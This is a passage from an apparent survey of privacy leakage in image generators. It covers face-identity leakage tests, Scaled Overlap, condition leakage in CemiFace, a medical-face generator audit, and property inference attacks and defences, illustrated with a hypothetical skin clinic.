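The labels are also uncertain. When the labels on one celebrity's photographs differ, Han and colleagues use the majority label. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024), an earlier study of 3,900 models, each fine-tuned on 21 pictures of one celebrity, did the same and predicted only the five attributes with the most reliable labels.

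Reading the weights can also protect people. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find shared files made to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Moderators can't rely on uploaders' descriptions, and generating pictures to check a file may be illegal. The researchers used the age of the people in harmless training pictures as a stand-in. They found that $u_1$, the output direction of the strongest component, identified what a file had been trained on, and that the method also worked across different base models. The signal survived when they added noise to the weights, rescaled them or stored them less precisely, so an uploader could not easily hide it in these ways. For the same reason, these changes would probably not protect the privacy of someone who shares a file made from their own photographs.

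Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a small model on each patient's photographs, to show her how a treatment might change her skin, and stores the model files under the patients' names. Anyone who obtained the files could sort the patients by apparent age or sex without seeing a picture. If the files had no names, the attacker would still know these attributes for 5,000 people, but would need to generate their faces or find some other link to identify them.

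### Scoring one attribute directly

Very few studies measure the leakage of a named sensitive attribute against a proper baseline. Alper and colleagues measured the resemblance of whole faces, Carlini and colleagues the distance between images, and Di and colleagues the copying of regions. Han and colleagues and *Learning on LoRAs* predicted named attributes, but from files that each contained one person. None of these experiments shows how much more often a generator trained on thousands of people reveals an attribute such as a scar or an illness for people in its training set than for comparable people outside it.

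Some tests that do count sensitive content have no control group. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that prompts image generators with descriptions of pictures, has another AI model judge whether the results contain private information, and calculates

$$\text{privacy score} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{images with a leak}}{\text{all images}}\right) \times 100\%.$$

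The formula doesn't distinguish a real person's details from invented ones. If the judge counts a legible name on a hospital wristband as private information, a generator that invents convincing wristbands will score worse than one that can't draw letters.

The clinic could test for leakage directly by combining inpainting with held-out patients. It would exclude a random half of its patients from the training set. After training, the tester would cover the neck in one photograph of every patient and have the generator complete each picture 100 times. Someone who doesn't know which patients were in the training set would then count the completions with a scar in the right place. The test would have to include patients without scars, since a generator that puts scars on everybody would otherwise appear to reveal a great deal about the patients. The tester would also run an imputation model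 on the visible part of each picture, because age or an old burn on the chin may make a scar on the neck easier to guess.

Rare attributes would be hard to test even in this way. If 2% of the clinic's 5,000 patients have a scar on the neck, each half contains only about 50 of these patients. Suppose the generator usually restores the scar for 15 of the 50 training subjects and 5 of the 50 held-out patients. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 35. If only one patient has a particular mark, there is no held-out group to compare her with, so the tester would have to retrain the generator without her.

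## Does a generated face belong to a real person?

A search for near-copies can miss identity leakage, in which the clinic's generator produces a new picture of a patient's recognisable face. Testers look for this leakage using face recognition models (recognisers), which compute face embeddings.

### The nearest-face test

The usual test has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of every real face in the training set and of every generated face.
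2. Compare pairs of photographs that show different people, and choose a similarity threshold that only a small share of these pairs exceed. This share is the false match rate.
3. Find the real face most similar to each generated face.
4. Report the share of generated faces whose nearest real face is above the threshold.

A common choice is a false match rate of 0.1%, the minimum standard that Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommends for automated passport gates. A gate compares one traveller with one passport photograph, so it wrongly accepts about one impostor in 1,000. The nearest-face test compares each generated face with the whole training set. Against 100,000 strangers, the expected number of false matches for a single face is

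$$100{,}000 \times 0.001 = 100.$$

If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a face matches at least one of $N$ strangers at a false match rate $f$ is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^N.$$

The chance of at least one false match is practically 1 for 100,000 strangers and 99.3% for the clinic's 5,000 patients, so a generator trained on none of the patients would fail the test on almost every face. To bring the chance down to 1%, the clinic would need a false match rate of about one in 500,000. Real comparisons are not independent, because a face with common features resembles many strangers and an unusual face resembles few. False matches are therefore concentrated on some faces, and fewer faces have at least one, but the expected total stays the same.

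### Early evidence, from 2021 to 2024

In *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (2021), Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn tested whether a StyleGAN2 generator trained on FFHQ's Flickr portraits leaked identity information. Instead of searching for the closest match, they compared random pairs of training photographs with random pairs of one training photograph and one generated face. They reasoned that if the mixed pairs were more similar on average than the training pairs, information about identity must have passed into the generated faces.

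Of the five recognisers Tinsley and colleagues used, ArcFace and SphereFace rated the mixed pairs as more similar, two others rated them as slightly less similar, and the most accurate, a commercial product, showed no clear difference. At a threshold where ArcFace falsely matched one in 1,000 pairs of real people, it matched mixed pairs 6.6 times as often. Tinsley and colleagues concluded that people in the training set face a higher risk of a false match than people outside it, but they did not compare the generated faces with anyone outside the training set. They also used a setting that keeps generated faces close to the model's average face, and such faces may resemble everybody a little more, including people outside the training set.

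In *This Person (Probably) Exists*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) used a better control. They trained StyleGAN on 40,000 photographs of 111 people. They also trained a classifier to recognise 8,631 people, including those 111, from photographs that the generator had not used. They then generated about 17,000 faces, two for every person the classifier could recognise, and used the classifier to identify the person each face most resembled. They predicted that anyone identified about 20 times or more was in the training set. This was true of 41 of the 59 people they picked, a precision of 69.5%. Picking people at random would have given 1.3%.

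An attacker therefore doesn't need the photograph that the developer used, which an ordinary membership test requires. A few holiday pictures of the same person may be enough. The method worked much less well when the generator learned from a more varied set of 880 people. Only 3 of the 21 suspects it named were correct, little better than chance. But variety did not protect people with many photographs. In another experiment, the training set contained 80 people with 300 photographs each and 2,000 people with 20 each. The test named 32 suspects, and 18 of them were among the 80. A patient whom the clinic photographed at every visit for years would be more exposed than one who came once.

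Webster told MIT Technology Review that people could also use the method to check whether someone had trained a model on their data without consent (*AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces*).

By 2024, researchers were publishing large sets of synthetic faces so that face recognisers could be trained without photographs scraped from the web. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, compared every picture in six such sets with every real picture used to train that set's generator. For almost every synthetic picture, the similarity to the nearest real face was above the match threshold, even with the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.01%. But among the most similar pairs, some pictures contained no face. Others showed young children, who are hard for both recognisers and people to tell apart, and some pairs did not look like the same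 person.

They kept only the pairs that several observers unanimously judged to show leakage, and found some in all six sets. One of these was DCFace, whose makers had already removed faces that were too similar to the training data. These pairs are good evidence that individual faces leaked, but they don't show how often this happens, and the comparison had no control. Comparing DCFace with its training photographs means searching about 250 billion pairs, and the closest few may look convincing by chance. To test this, they could have also shown the observers an equal number of the closest pairs of real strangers, without saying which were which.

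### Phantom leakage

In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (October 2026) ran the nearest-face test on nine synthetic face sets with five recognisers. They compared each set with four collections of real photographs, including some that the set's makers had never used. A sound test should find no leakage from the unused collections, but this one found a great deal, which they call phantom leakage. In all nine sets, at least 99.9% of the faces matched someone in CASIA-WebFace and someone in WebFace4M, two collections of web photographs, whether or not the makers had used them.

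The table shows the share of faces in HyperFace, one of the sets, that the test classified as leaked at a false match rate of 0.1%. The last column uses the average similarity from all five recognisers.

| Real collection | Used to train HyperFace's generator? | IResNet18 | TransFace | EdgeFace | Five recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Yes | 0.3% | 57.4% | 97.4% | 8.8% |
| FFHQ | Yes | 7.5% | 88.1% | 99.4% | 42.4% |
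| WebFace4M | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CASIA-WebFace | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Almost none or almost all of the faces in HyperFace appeared to leak from CelebA, depending on which face recogniser was used. Every face also appeared to leak from a collection that the generator had not used.

The size of the collections explains much of this. CASIA-WebFace has about 494,000 pictures, so at a false match rate of 0.1% each synthetic face should match nearly 500 of them by chance. Some phantom matches could be real leaks, because collections scraped from the web often contain the same celebrities, so a person in an unused collection may also be in a used one. But this overlap can hardly account for all of them, since SynFace's generator was trained on FFHQ's Flickr portraits and every SynFace picture still matched someone in CASIA-WebFace. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also compared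 real people in CASIA-WebFace with their closest strangers. With EdgeFace, the closest strangers were above the threshold too, and they were even more similar than the closest faces from CemiFace, another of the nine sets.

The disagreement between recognisers may come partly from the threshold. Borsukiewicz and colleagues set it using pairs of different people from LFW, a standard collection for testing recognisers. The usual LFW protocol has only 3,000 such pairs, so at a false match rate of 0.1%, the three most similar pairs determine the threshold. Recognisers also make systematic mistakes. In *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, one photograph of a person in a face mask was among the closest matches for seven different synthetic sets. A recogniser that handles masks badly is a more likely explanation than all seven sets leaking the same person.

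### From the data-copying test to Scaled Overlap

Instead of asking whether a generated face passes a fixed threshold, a tester can ask whether it is closer to the training data than a new real face would be. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, designed such a test for any kind of generated data. Let $A$ be the distance from a held-out item to its nearest training item, and $B$ the same distance for a generated item. The test estimates

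$$\Delta = \Pr(B > A).$$

If the generator has learned the data perfectly without copying, a generated item is as likely to be farther from the training set than a held-out item as closer to it, and $\Delta$ is one half. A lower value means generated items lie too close to the training data. The estimate of $\Delta$ pairs every generated item with every held-out one and takes the fraction of pairs in which the generated item is farther away. The number of such pairs is the Mann–Whitney U statistic. Suppose three held-out faces have distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and three generated faces have distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The generated face is farther away in two of the nine pairs, so $\Delta$ is about 0.22. With more faces, a value that low would be strong evidence of copying.

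Borsukiewicz and colleagues adapted this test to faces and called the result Scaled Overlap (SO). They use similarity instead of distance, so a high score points to leakage. They also had to do without held-out people, because the makers of synthetic sets usually train on a whole collection. In place of the held-out distances, they take each real face's similarity to its closest stranger in the same collection. The score is

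$$\mathrm{SO} = 100 \int_{-1}^{1} f_S(x)\, F_R(x)\, dx,$$

where $f_S$ is the distribution of the synthetic faces' similarities to their nearest real faces, and $F_R(x)$ is the share of real faces whose closest stranger has a similarity below $x$. In words, pick one synthetic face and one real face at random. SO is the percentage of such picks in which the synthetic face is more similar to its nearest real face than the real face is to its closest stranger.

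If the synthetic faces follow the same distribution as the real ones, $f_S$ equals $f_R$, the derivative of $F_R$. Since $F_R$ rises from 0 to 1,

$$\mathrm{SO} = 100 \int_{-1}^{1} F_R'(x)\, F_R(x)\, dx = 100 \left[\frac{F_R(x)^2}{2}\right]_{-1}^{1} = 50.$$

A score of 50 therefore means that synthetic faces are as close to real people as real people are to one another. The calculation doesn't use a false match rate, and a recogniser that rates all faces as too similar affects both the synthetic-to-real and the real-to-real comparisons. Borsukiewicz and colleagues checked the score by mixing real photographs into 100,000 HyperFace images, and the score rose in proportion to the share of real photographs.

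The neutral point of 50 assumes that generated faces are as varied and realistic as photographs. A generator whose faces look slightly artificial to a recogniser will tend to score below 50 even if it leaks some people's faces. One that produces mainly average-looking faces could score above 50 without having copied anyone, because average faces have closer neighbours.

### Three sets above the neutral point

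Synthetic sets contain many pictures of each invented person, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues calculated SO in two ways. The picture-level score compares single pictures. The identity-level score compares the average embedding of all pictures of each person. Averaging cancels out much of the effect of pose and lighting. Only three of the 36 combinations of a synthetic set and a real collection scored above 50 at the identity level. The table shows these three, with three others for comparison.

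| Synthetic set | Real collection | Role of the real collection | Picture-level SO | Identity-level SO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Source of the identities | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Training data | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Training data | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | None | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| CemiFace | CASIA-WebFace | Training data | 19.3 | 44.4 |
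| HyperFace | CASIA-WebFace | None | 5.3 | 5.1 |

All three high scores involve a collection that the makers had used, and no unused collection scored above 47.6. Scaled Overlap therefore avoids the phantom leakage that made the threshold test useless. The evidence of leakage is very strong for CemiFace and fairly strong for SFace2. It is weaker for IDNet, whose score of 57.1 is 9.5 points above the highest score for an unused collection.

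One of the five recognisers may have raised the CASIA-WebFace scores, because it was trained on that collection. Training teaches a recogniser to separate the people in the collection, so it rates them as less alike than people it was not trained on. But every comparison used this recogniser, and sets whose generators had not used CASIA-WebFace scored at most 20.8 against it, so the effect is probably too small to explain SFace2's score of 68.5.

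Borsukiewicz and colleagues also checked whether synthetic faces resemble one real person or a mixture. They took the ten real pictures closest to each synthetic picture and counted the people in them, usually finding six to eight. When compared with CASIA-WebFace, one person dominated the ten for 6.6% of the pictures in SFace2 and 5.6% in IDNet. So even in these two sets, most faces look like blends, and a minority look like someone in particular.

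Weaker traces of the training data can survive even when the faces stay private. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) examined face recognisers trained only on synthetic faces and tried to identify which of seven real collections the developers had trained the generator on. They succeeded in 54.5% of cases. A correct answer reveals the collection but doesn't identify anyone in it.

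### Leakage through the condition

CemiFace's highest score is against a collection that its generator did not train on. A generator needs an extra input, called a condition, to draw the same invented person many times. The condition fixes the identity while pose and lighting vary. If it comes from a real person, the generated faces may resemble that person even if no photograph of that person was in the training data. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call this identity-space leakage and distinguish it from training-data leakage.

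*CemiFace* (Sun, Patras and colleagues, 2024) describes making the set with a diffusion model trained on CASIA-WebFace. For each invented person, the model received the embedding of one photograph of a real person from WebFace4M and a target for how similar the new faces should be to it. The target could range from −1 to 1 and was set to 0, about the similarity of two unrelated people. The generated faces averaged about 0.29, so they still somewhat resembled the real people in the photographs.

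One version of CemiFace, a supposedly synthetic set of 550,000 pictures, also includes unaltered photographs of about 10,000 real people. Sun and colleagues generated 50 pictures of each invented person, then added five copies of the real photograph used to condition the generator. They adopted this step from DCFace, where the repeated pictures were themselves generated.

The copies might have been the whole explanation for the high score, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues left them out and calculated SO again. They report 0.89 at the identity level and 0.49 at the picture level. On the scale they use everywhere else, these numbers would mean that the leakage had vanished, but they conclude that it persists throughout the set. The new values must be on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes them 89 and 49. A quick calculation supports this reading. If the 50 generated pictures per person score 49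 and the five copies score 100, all 55 together should score

$$\frac{50 \times 49 + 5 \times 100}{55} \approx 53.6,$$

and the reported picture-level score with the copies is 53.7. Without them, single pictures are no closer to real people than strangers are to each other, but the average of an invented person's pictures is still much too close to someone real. Anyone who collected all 50 pictures could learn more about the original person's face than any one of them shows.

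Retraining CemiFace's generator without a person's photographs would not remove this leak, because the face did not come from the generator's training data. A counterfactual test has to remove the person from every step, including the choice of conditions. The clinic could make the same mistake if it trained a generator only on public portraits and then used its patients' photographs as conditions.

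Real photographs were also hardly necessary as conditions. When Sun and colleagues used faces from another generator instead, the average accuracy of recognisers trained on the result fell only from 91.64% to 91.49%. Those faces may also leak information about the people in that generator's training images, but using them avoids deliberately publishing a likeness of a known person.

### A medical generator tested with held-out patients

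*FaceKit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published case to the skin clinic, a generator of faces of people with rare genetic diseases. The researchers trained it on 4,559 photographs of patients, many of them children, with 50 different conditions. Many of these conditions change the shape of the face in ways that doctors use for diagnosis. The researchers wanted to share the generator so that others could make extra training pictures, and tested its privacy first.

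The released generator had been trained on every photograph, so no patients were left to serve as a control. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second generator in the same way on 3,602 photographs of 2,547 patients and held out all photographs of the other 661 patients. They then measured how close each generated face came to the nearest training photograph of someone with the same disease, and did the same for the held-out photographs. Comparing faces within a disease matters because children with the same syndrome often look alike.

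The thresholds came from the held-out patients. At the 1% setting, the threshold is the distance below which 1% of held-out photographs fall. If the generator reproduces patients' faces, more than 1% of the generated faces should fall below it. The test was repeated with three recognisers and with LPIPS, which measures how alike two pictures look as a whole.

| Held-out photographs flagged | Generated, ArcFace | Generated, AdaFace | Generated, LVFace | Generated, LPIPS |
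|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 2.78% | 3.39% | 3.01% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 12.73% | 16.01% | 15.40% | 26.4% |

All three recognisers flagged generated faces less often than photographs of patients who were not in the generator's training data. LPIPS flagged the generated faces more often at every setting from 2% upward. Chen and colleagues attribute this to lighting, texture and pose, which the generator learned along with the faces. LPIPS could barely distinguish two photographs of the same patient from photographs of two different patients, so a low LPIPS distance is weak evidence that two images show the same person.

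The recognisers' result is only partly reassuring, because they could easily distinguish the generated faces as a group from real ones. Generated faces that sit apart from all real faces will produce few matches, whether or not the generator has retained anyone. A fairer comparison measures whether the same generated faces lie closer to the training patients than to the held-out ones. Chen and colleagues also did this, using a measure where zero means no difference. They found small shifts toward the training patients of 0.013, 0.020 and 0.012 for the three recognisers. Only AdaFace's 95% confidence interval, from 0.003 to 0.036, excluded zero. They interpret this as a slight pull toward the training set as a whole, and the shifts are too small to show much more, though a little leakage would also produce shifts in this direction.

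The 0.17% represents eight of the 4,746 generated images in which the software detected a face. To fall below that threshold, a face must have an ArcFace similarity of at least 0.68 to a training photograph, which is high for two strangers. About ten held-out photographs were just as close to a training patient, but some of those may show siblings of training patients, since the diseases are genetic. If so, the control group makes the test too lenient. The patients concerned would learn more from seeing the eight faces beside their nearest training photographs than from the percentages.

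Across the 50 diseases, Chen and colleagues found no link between the number of training patients and how close the generated faces came to them, although people with the rarest diseases might seem most at risk because the generator has few faces to learn from. For the four diseases with only 13 to 19 training patients, the probability that a generated face was closer to the training patients than a held-out face was 0.55, 0.62 and 0.48 for the three recognisers, where 0.5 is neutral. The uncertainty was large, so there could still be a real effect in these small groups. The released generator was also trained on the held-out patients' photographs, so the conclusion about it is indirect.

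### People these tests can miss

Recognisers make more mistakes on children and, as the study by Alper and colleagues suggested, on Black and Asian people. If a recogniser places the faces of one group too close together, it will rate strangers in that group as very similar, and a leaked face will not stand out. Averaging five recognisers helps only when their mistakes differ, and recognisers trained on similar celebrity photographs may make the same ones. A single baseline for everyone mostly reflects the largest group, so a tester can reduce the problem by calculating a separate baseline for each group, for example by comparing generated faces of Black women with real Black women and their closest strangers.

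Like the AUC, a score for a whole set can hide a few exposed people. Suppose that 10,000 synthetic faces have an SO of 20, and that ten of them are replaced by perfect likenesses of real patients, each scoring 100. The new score is

$$0.999 \times 20 + 0.001 \times 100 = 20.08.$$

Even large-scale copying can go undetected in this way. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a generator that returns an exact training item 40% of the time and a poor imitation otherwise. The poor imitations lie so far from the training data that they cancel out the copies in the test by Meehan and colleagues, which then detects nothing. Meehan and colleagues had foreseen this problem and suggested dividing the data into regions and testing each one separately.

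Bhattacharjee and colleagues go further and examine the small region around each training item. They define copying as producing results in that region much more often than such results occur naturally. For example, one real face in 100,000 might be as close to a certain patient's as her sister's is. If one generated face in 1,000 is that close, the generator produces her likeness 100 times too often, whatever the average for the set. The natural rate is hard to estimate because so few real photographs fall into such a small region.

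Like extraction tests, the nearest-face test, Scaled Overlap and the FaceKit audit would probably miss a patient's birthmark on an invented face. Developers train face recognisers to give a person the same embedding with or without glasses, make-up or a fresh wound, so the embedding keeps little information about skin. To find such a leak, the clinic would have to compare the marks themselves. It could crop the patch of skin from each generated picture and check whether it resembles the skin of training patients more closely than that of patients held out of training.

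## What do generated images reveal about the group a model was trained on?

A marketing firm downloads the 10,000 invented faces that the skin clinic has put online and counts how many have acne scars. If the generator has learned its data well, acne scars will be about as common among these faces as among the patients. The firm therefore learns roughly what share of the patients have acne scars, which the clinic never published, even if none of the invented faces resembles a patient.

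Property inference means inferring facts about the group a model was trained on, while attribute inference is about one person. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, point out that earlier work used "attribute inference" for both, and they prefer "distribution inference" for facts about a group. Readers therefore have to check whether an experiment's result is about one person or is a percentage for the group.

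### A guessing game with two training sets

Suri and Evans define the attack as a game. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether 20% or 40% of the clinic's patients have psoriasis.

1. The trainer tosses a coin to choose one of the two shares.
2. The trainer draws a training set at random from a population with that share.
3. The trainer trains a model on it and hands the model over.
4. The outsider guesses which share the trainer chose.

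The outsider's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = \left|\Pr[\text{guess } 40\% \mid 40\%] - \Pr[\text{guess } 40\% \mid 20\%]\right|.$$

Someone who ignores the model has an advantage of zero. The advantage is 0.8 for someone who says "40%" in nine out of ten games where that is true and in one out of ten where it is false.

In membership inference, the two possible training sets differ in only one photograph. Here the trainer draws a fresh set each time, and the two sets may have no patients in common, so the outsider can win only by learning about the population the patients came from.

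The game covers only two candidate shares, which the outsider has to name in advance. Most attacks on image generators instead estimate the share directly.

### Counting faces and correcting the count

For the simplest estimate, the attacker generates many faces, has a classifier label each one as having the attribute or not, and counts the positive labels. The count then needs a correction because classifiers mislabel some faces.

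Two numbers describe those mistakes. Sensitivity is another name for the true positive rate, and specificity is 100% minus the false positive rate. If the true share among the generated faces is $p$, the expected share of positive labels is

$$q = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the corrected estimate:

$$p = \frac{q - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

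Suppose that a classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% labels 400 of 1,000 generated faces as having acne scars. The corrected share is

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.10}{0.85} \approx 0.35,$$

with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/1000}\,/\,0.85$, or just under 2 percentage points. This assumes that the attacker knows the two error rates exactly. If the specificity were really 85%, the same 400 labels would imply a share of 31%.

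Rare attributes are much harder to count. If 1% of the faces have a certain birthmark, the same classifier labels about 11% of them positive, and nearly all of those labels are wrong. An attacker who thought the specificity was 91% instead of 90% would estimate that 2.2% of the faces have the birthmark, more than twice the true share.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models* that shows how much the correction matters. Their age classifier was right for 80% of people aged 18 to 20 and 90% of people in their thirties. If 90% of the faces belonged to the younger group, it would classify 73% of them all as younger. They conclude that an attacker must take care to find an unbiased classifier. But an attacker who knows the two error rates can also correct the result, since $(0.73 - 0.10)/0.70 = 0.90$.

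A classifier's error rates on one population may not hold for another. In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested a ready-made gender classifier on the Asian Face Age Dataset (AFAD), a collection of photographs of Asian people. When men made up 30% of the training photographs, the classifier labelled 56% of those photographs and 59% of the generated faces as male, so most of the error came from the classifier rather than the generator. A careful attacker would label a few hundred of the generated faces by hand and use them to calculate the classifier's error rates.

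### How accurate are the estimates?

Zhou and colleagues were the first to try property inference on image generators. They trained generative adversarial networks on sets in which 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% of the people had a given attribute, with eight networks for each percentage, and labelled 20,000 pictures from each network. In *PriSampler*, Hu and Pang (2023) trained 20 diffusion models on either 1,000 or 50,000 CelebA photographs, of which between 10% and 50% showed men. Luo and colleagues compared diffusion models with adversarial networks and with a variational autoencoder, an older design that compresses pictures into a few numbers and rebuilds them. They trained each model on 6,000 pictures that were 32 pixels wide.

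| Study | Type of generator | Attribute | Pictures labelled | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Adversarial | Men, CelebA | 20,000 | 2.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Adversarial | Aged 18 to 20, AFAD | 20,000 | 9.7 |
| Hu and Pang | Diffusion | Men, CelebA | 500 or 50,000 | 1.0 to 3.9, by model type |
| Luo and colleagues | Diffusion | Men among smiling people, CelebA | 200 | 0.4 to 5.6 |
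| Luo and colleagues | Adversarial | Men among smiling people, CelebA | 200 | 9.1 to 16.6 |
| Luo and colleagues | Variational autoencoder | Men among smiling people, CelebA | 200 | 18.9 to 20.1 |

These errors, like the results of attacks on individuals, should be compared with a baseline. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, always guessing "50%" without looking at any pictures would give an average error of 12 points. An error of 2.4 points is much better than that, but 9.7 points is only slightly better. The age classifier was right only about 80% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues did not correct for its mistakes.

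They also tried a method for attackers who can choose the random numbers that the network turns into pictures. The attacker first trains 100 networks on data with known shares, then uses them to search for an informative set of inputs. With 100 pictures per network, the average error in estimating the share of men in CelebA was 9.8 percentage points, again not much better than always answering "50%". The method tended to be more accurate than using random pictures when the attacker could get fewer than about 150 pictures, but generating a few hundred more is usually far easier than training 100 networks.

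The comparison by Luo and colleagues has a different weakness. Men made up exactly half of the training photographs, so an attacker who always answered "50%" would have made no error. Their rows in the table therefore show how well each type of generator preserves an even split. Some did so badly, including an adversarial network that produced zeros 80% of the time after training on handwritten digits that were half zeros. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues varied the share from 10% to 90%, and the estimates from diffusion models were usually within 10 points of the truth. They averaged their results over ten runs. In a single run with 200 pictures, chance alone gives a standard error of about 3.5 points.

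The results from Hu and Pang are the most convincing, because they varied the share of men in the training data and used enough pictures. Their estimates changed little after about 500 pictures. The largest error was 6.8 percentage points, for a model trained on 30% men, where the classifier labelled 23% of the generated faces as men. When men were a minority, most of the errors were underestimates like this one. Either the generators produced too few men or the classifier missed some. The correction formula can fix only the classifier's errors, because it estimates the share of men among the generated faces, not among the training subjects.

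Hu and Pang also tested public diffusion models that other researchers had trained on FFHQ, a collection of Flickr portraits. Their estimates for eyeglasses, smiling, youth and gender were all within 4 percentage points of the shares measured in FFHQ. But FFHQ has no labels for these attributes, so they had measured those shares with the same classifier they used on the generated faces. If it mislabeled many young people as old, it would have done so in both sets of faces. The test therefore shows that the models reproduce the proportions the classifier measures in the training photographs, which may differ from the true ones.

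Suri and Evans offer a more intuitive scale for such errors. They ask how many records an outsider would have to draw at random from the original population to estimate the share equally well:

$$n = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\omega}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true share and $\omega$ is the average squared error. With a typical error of 3 points on a share of 50%, $n$ is $0.25/0.03^2$, or about 278. So the generated pictures give as accurate an estimate as 278 real photographs of randomly chosen patients. For comparison, Suri and Evans attacked classifiers that detect smiles in CelebA photographs. They had full access to the weights, but their estimate of the share of women was only as accurate as one from about 11 photographs. The attacks differ, but such a gap is unsurprising, because a smile detector outputs only "smiling" or "not smiling", while a face generator produces whole faces.

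For common attributes such as gender, Luo and colleagues needed no labelled photographs of their own because they could use CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with descriptions. They warn that CLIP may do badly on specialised tasks such as medical analysis, so the clinic's attackers would probably need a classifier trained on labelled pictures of lupus, or a dermatologist, to count cases of the disease.

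### Hiding a proportion

A clinic could hide the share of men among its patients by publishing equal numbers of male and female generated faces. The easiest way is to discard the surplus, but if 10% of the generated faces are male, the clinic has to discard 80% of all the generated faces to reach an even split. Balancing two independent attributes that each occur in 10% of faces would mean discarding 96%.

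Hu and Pang's defence, PriSampler, changes the images while the diffusion model is generating them. It needs no retraining and has two phases.

In the first phase, the owner generates many faces and saves a noisy copy of each from a certain point in the denoising process. A classifier labels the finished faces as male or female. The owner then fits a flat boundary, or hyperplane, that separates the noisy images that became male faces from those that became female faces.

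In the second phase, the model starts a new picture as usual and pauses at the same point. PriSampler pushes the noisy picture $x_t$ to one side of the boundary:

$$x_t' = x_t + \alpha h$$

The vector $h$ points across the boundary, and $\alpha$ sets the size and direction of the shift. The model then finishes denoising from $x_t'$. By shifting half of the images each way, the owner gets about half men and half women, regardless of the ratio in the training data.

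On CelebA, the share of men that an attacker would infer was always within 2 points of 50%, even when men made up 10% of the training images. Balancing gender and age together worked less well. In one test, 79% of the training photographs showed young people, and the share of young faces fell only to 57%. Hu and Pang suggest that the two attributes are entangled, so changing one also shifts the other.

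The images scored worse on FID, which rose from between 23 and 26 to between 40 and 49 for one type of diffusion model. Hu and Pang say that the faces still look realistic and attribute the rise to reduced variety, since the push limits the images to part of the range that the model could produce. Part of the rise may also come from how they calculated FID. They compared the images with the training photographs, of which only 20% or 30% showed men, so even a perfect set of faces with 50% men would have scored worse than one that matched the training proportion.

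PriSampler hides only the attributes the model's owner thought of. It also works only while the owner controls image generation, because anyone with the weights can generate faces without it. Changing the training set would also protect against people who have the weights. Luo and colleagues selected training pictures so that the share of the protected attribute moved far from its true value. The attack then did about as well as random guessing, and classifiers trained on the generated CelebA faces lost at most about 4% of their accuracy. Differential privacy can't replace either method, because it doesn't hide the shares of large groups.

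### Was anyone like this in the data?

An attribute's share of the training set is of little use when the attribute is very rare, but an attacker may only want to know whether the set contained anyone with that attribute. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this property existence inference in *Property Existence Inference against Generative Models*. The attribute can even be a person's identity, in which case the attacker tries to find out whether the developer used any photograph of that person.

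The attacker collects a few pictures that have the attribute and uses the model to generate about 10,000 pictures. A neural network turns all of them into embeddings in which pictures with the same attribute lie close together. For each collected picture, the attacker adds up its similarities to the closest generated ones, after adjusting for generated pictures that resemble almost everything. A total above a threshold suggests that the attribute was in the training data. The attacker chooses the threshold by training other models on known data.

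Wang and colleagues tested 18 generators, six on each of three collections. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.98 for kinds of object in ImageNet and 0.95 to 0.97 for car models in CompCars. Eleven of these 12 generators had an AUC above 0.9. For the identities of people in CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution subset of CelebA, the AUC was only 0.62 to 0.64. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test found 2.3% to 3.7% of the people in the data.

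To draw car models properly, a generator has to learn the fixed differences between them, while two strangers' faces may differ only subtly. Wang and colleagues also had just three pictures of each person, and report that using more raised the AUC for faces above 0.74. Neither the results for faces nor those for cars are therefore a good guide to the risk that a determined attacker poses to people.

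Enlarging the training set barely reduced the leakage. When Wang and colleagues increased it from 5,000 to 30,000 faces, the AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.64 for diffusion models and hardly changed for the other two designs. They conclude that overfitting, where a model fits its training examples more closely than new ones, is not the main cause. This makes sense because a generator can learn what a particular model of car looks like without storing any one photograph of it.

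They also tested Stable Diffusion to see whether its training data included an artist's work. They covered a large part of each painting, had the model fill in the missing area, and measured how well the result matched the original. The AUC was 0.75, but the comparison was weak. Nobody can easily show that an artist is missing from billions of web pictures, so the "absent artists" were groups of photographs that software had restyled as oil paintings. Stable Diffusion may be better at completing real paintings than filtered photographs, whether or not it was trained on them. The researchers had also chosen the 100 real artists because the model could already imitate them by name, which made them easier to detect than most.

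### A leak, or the model doing its job?

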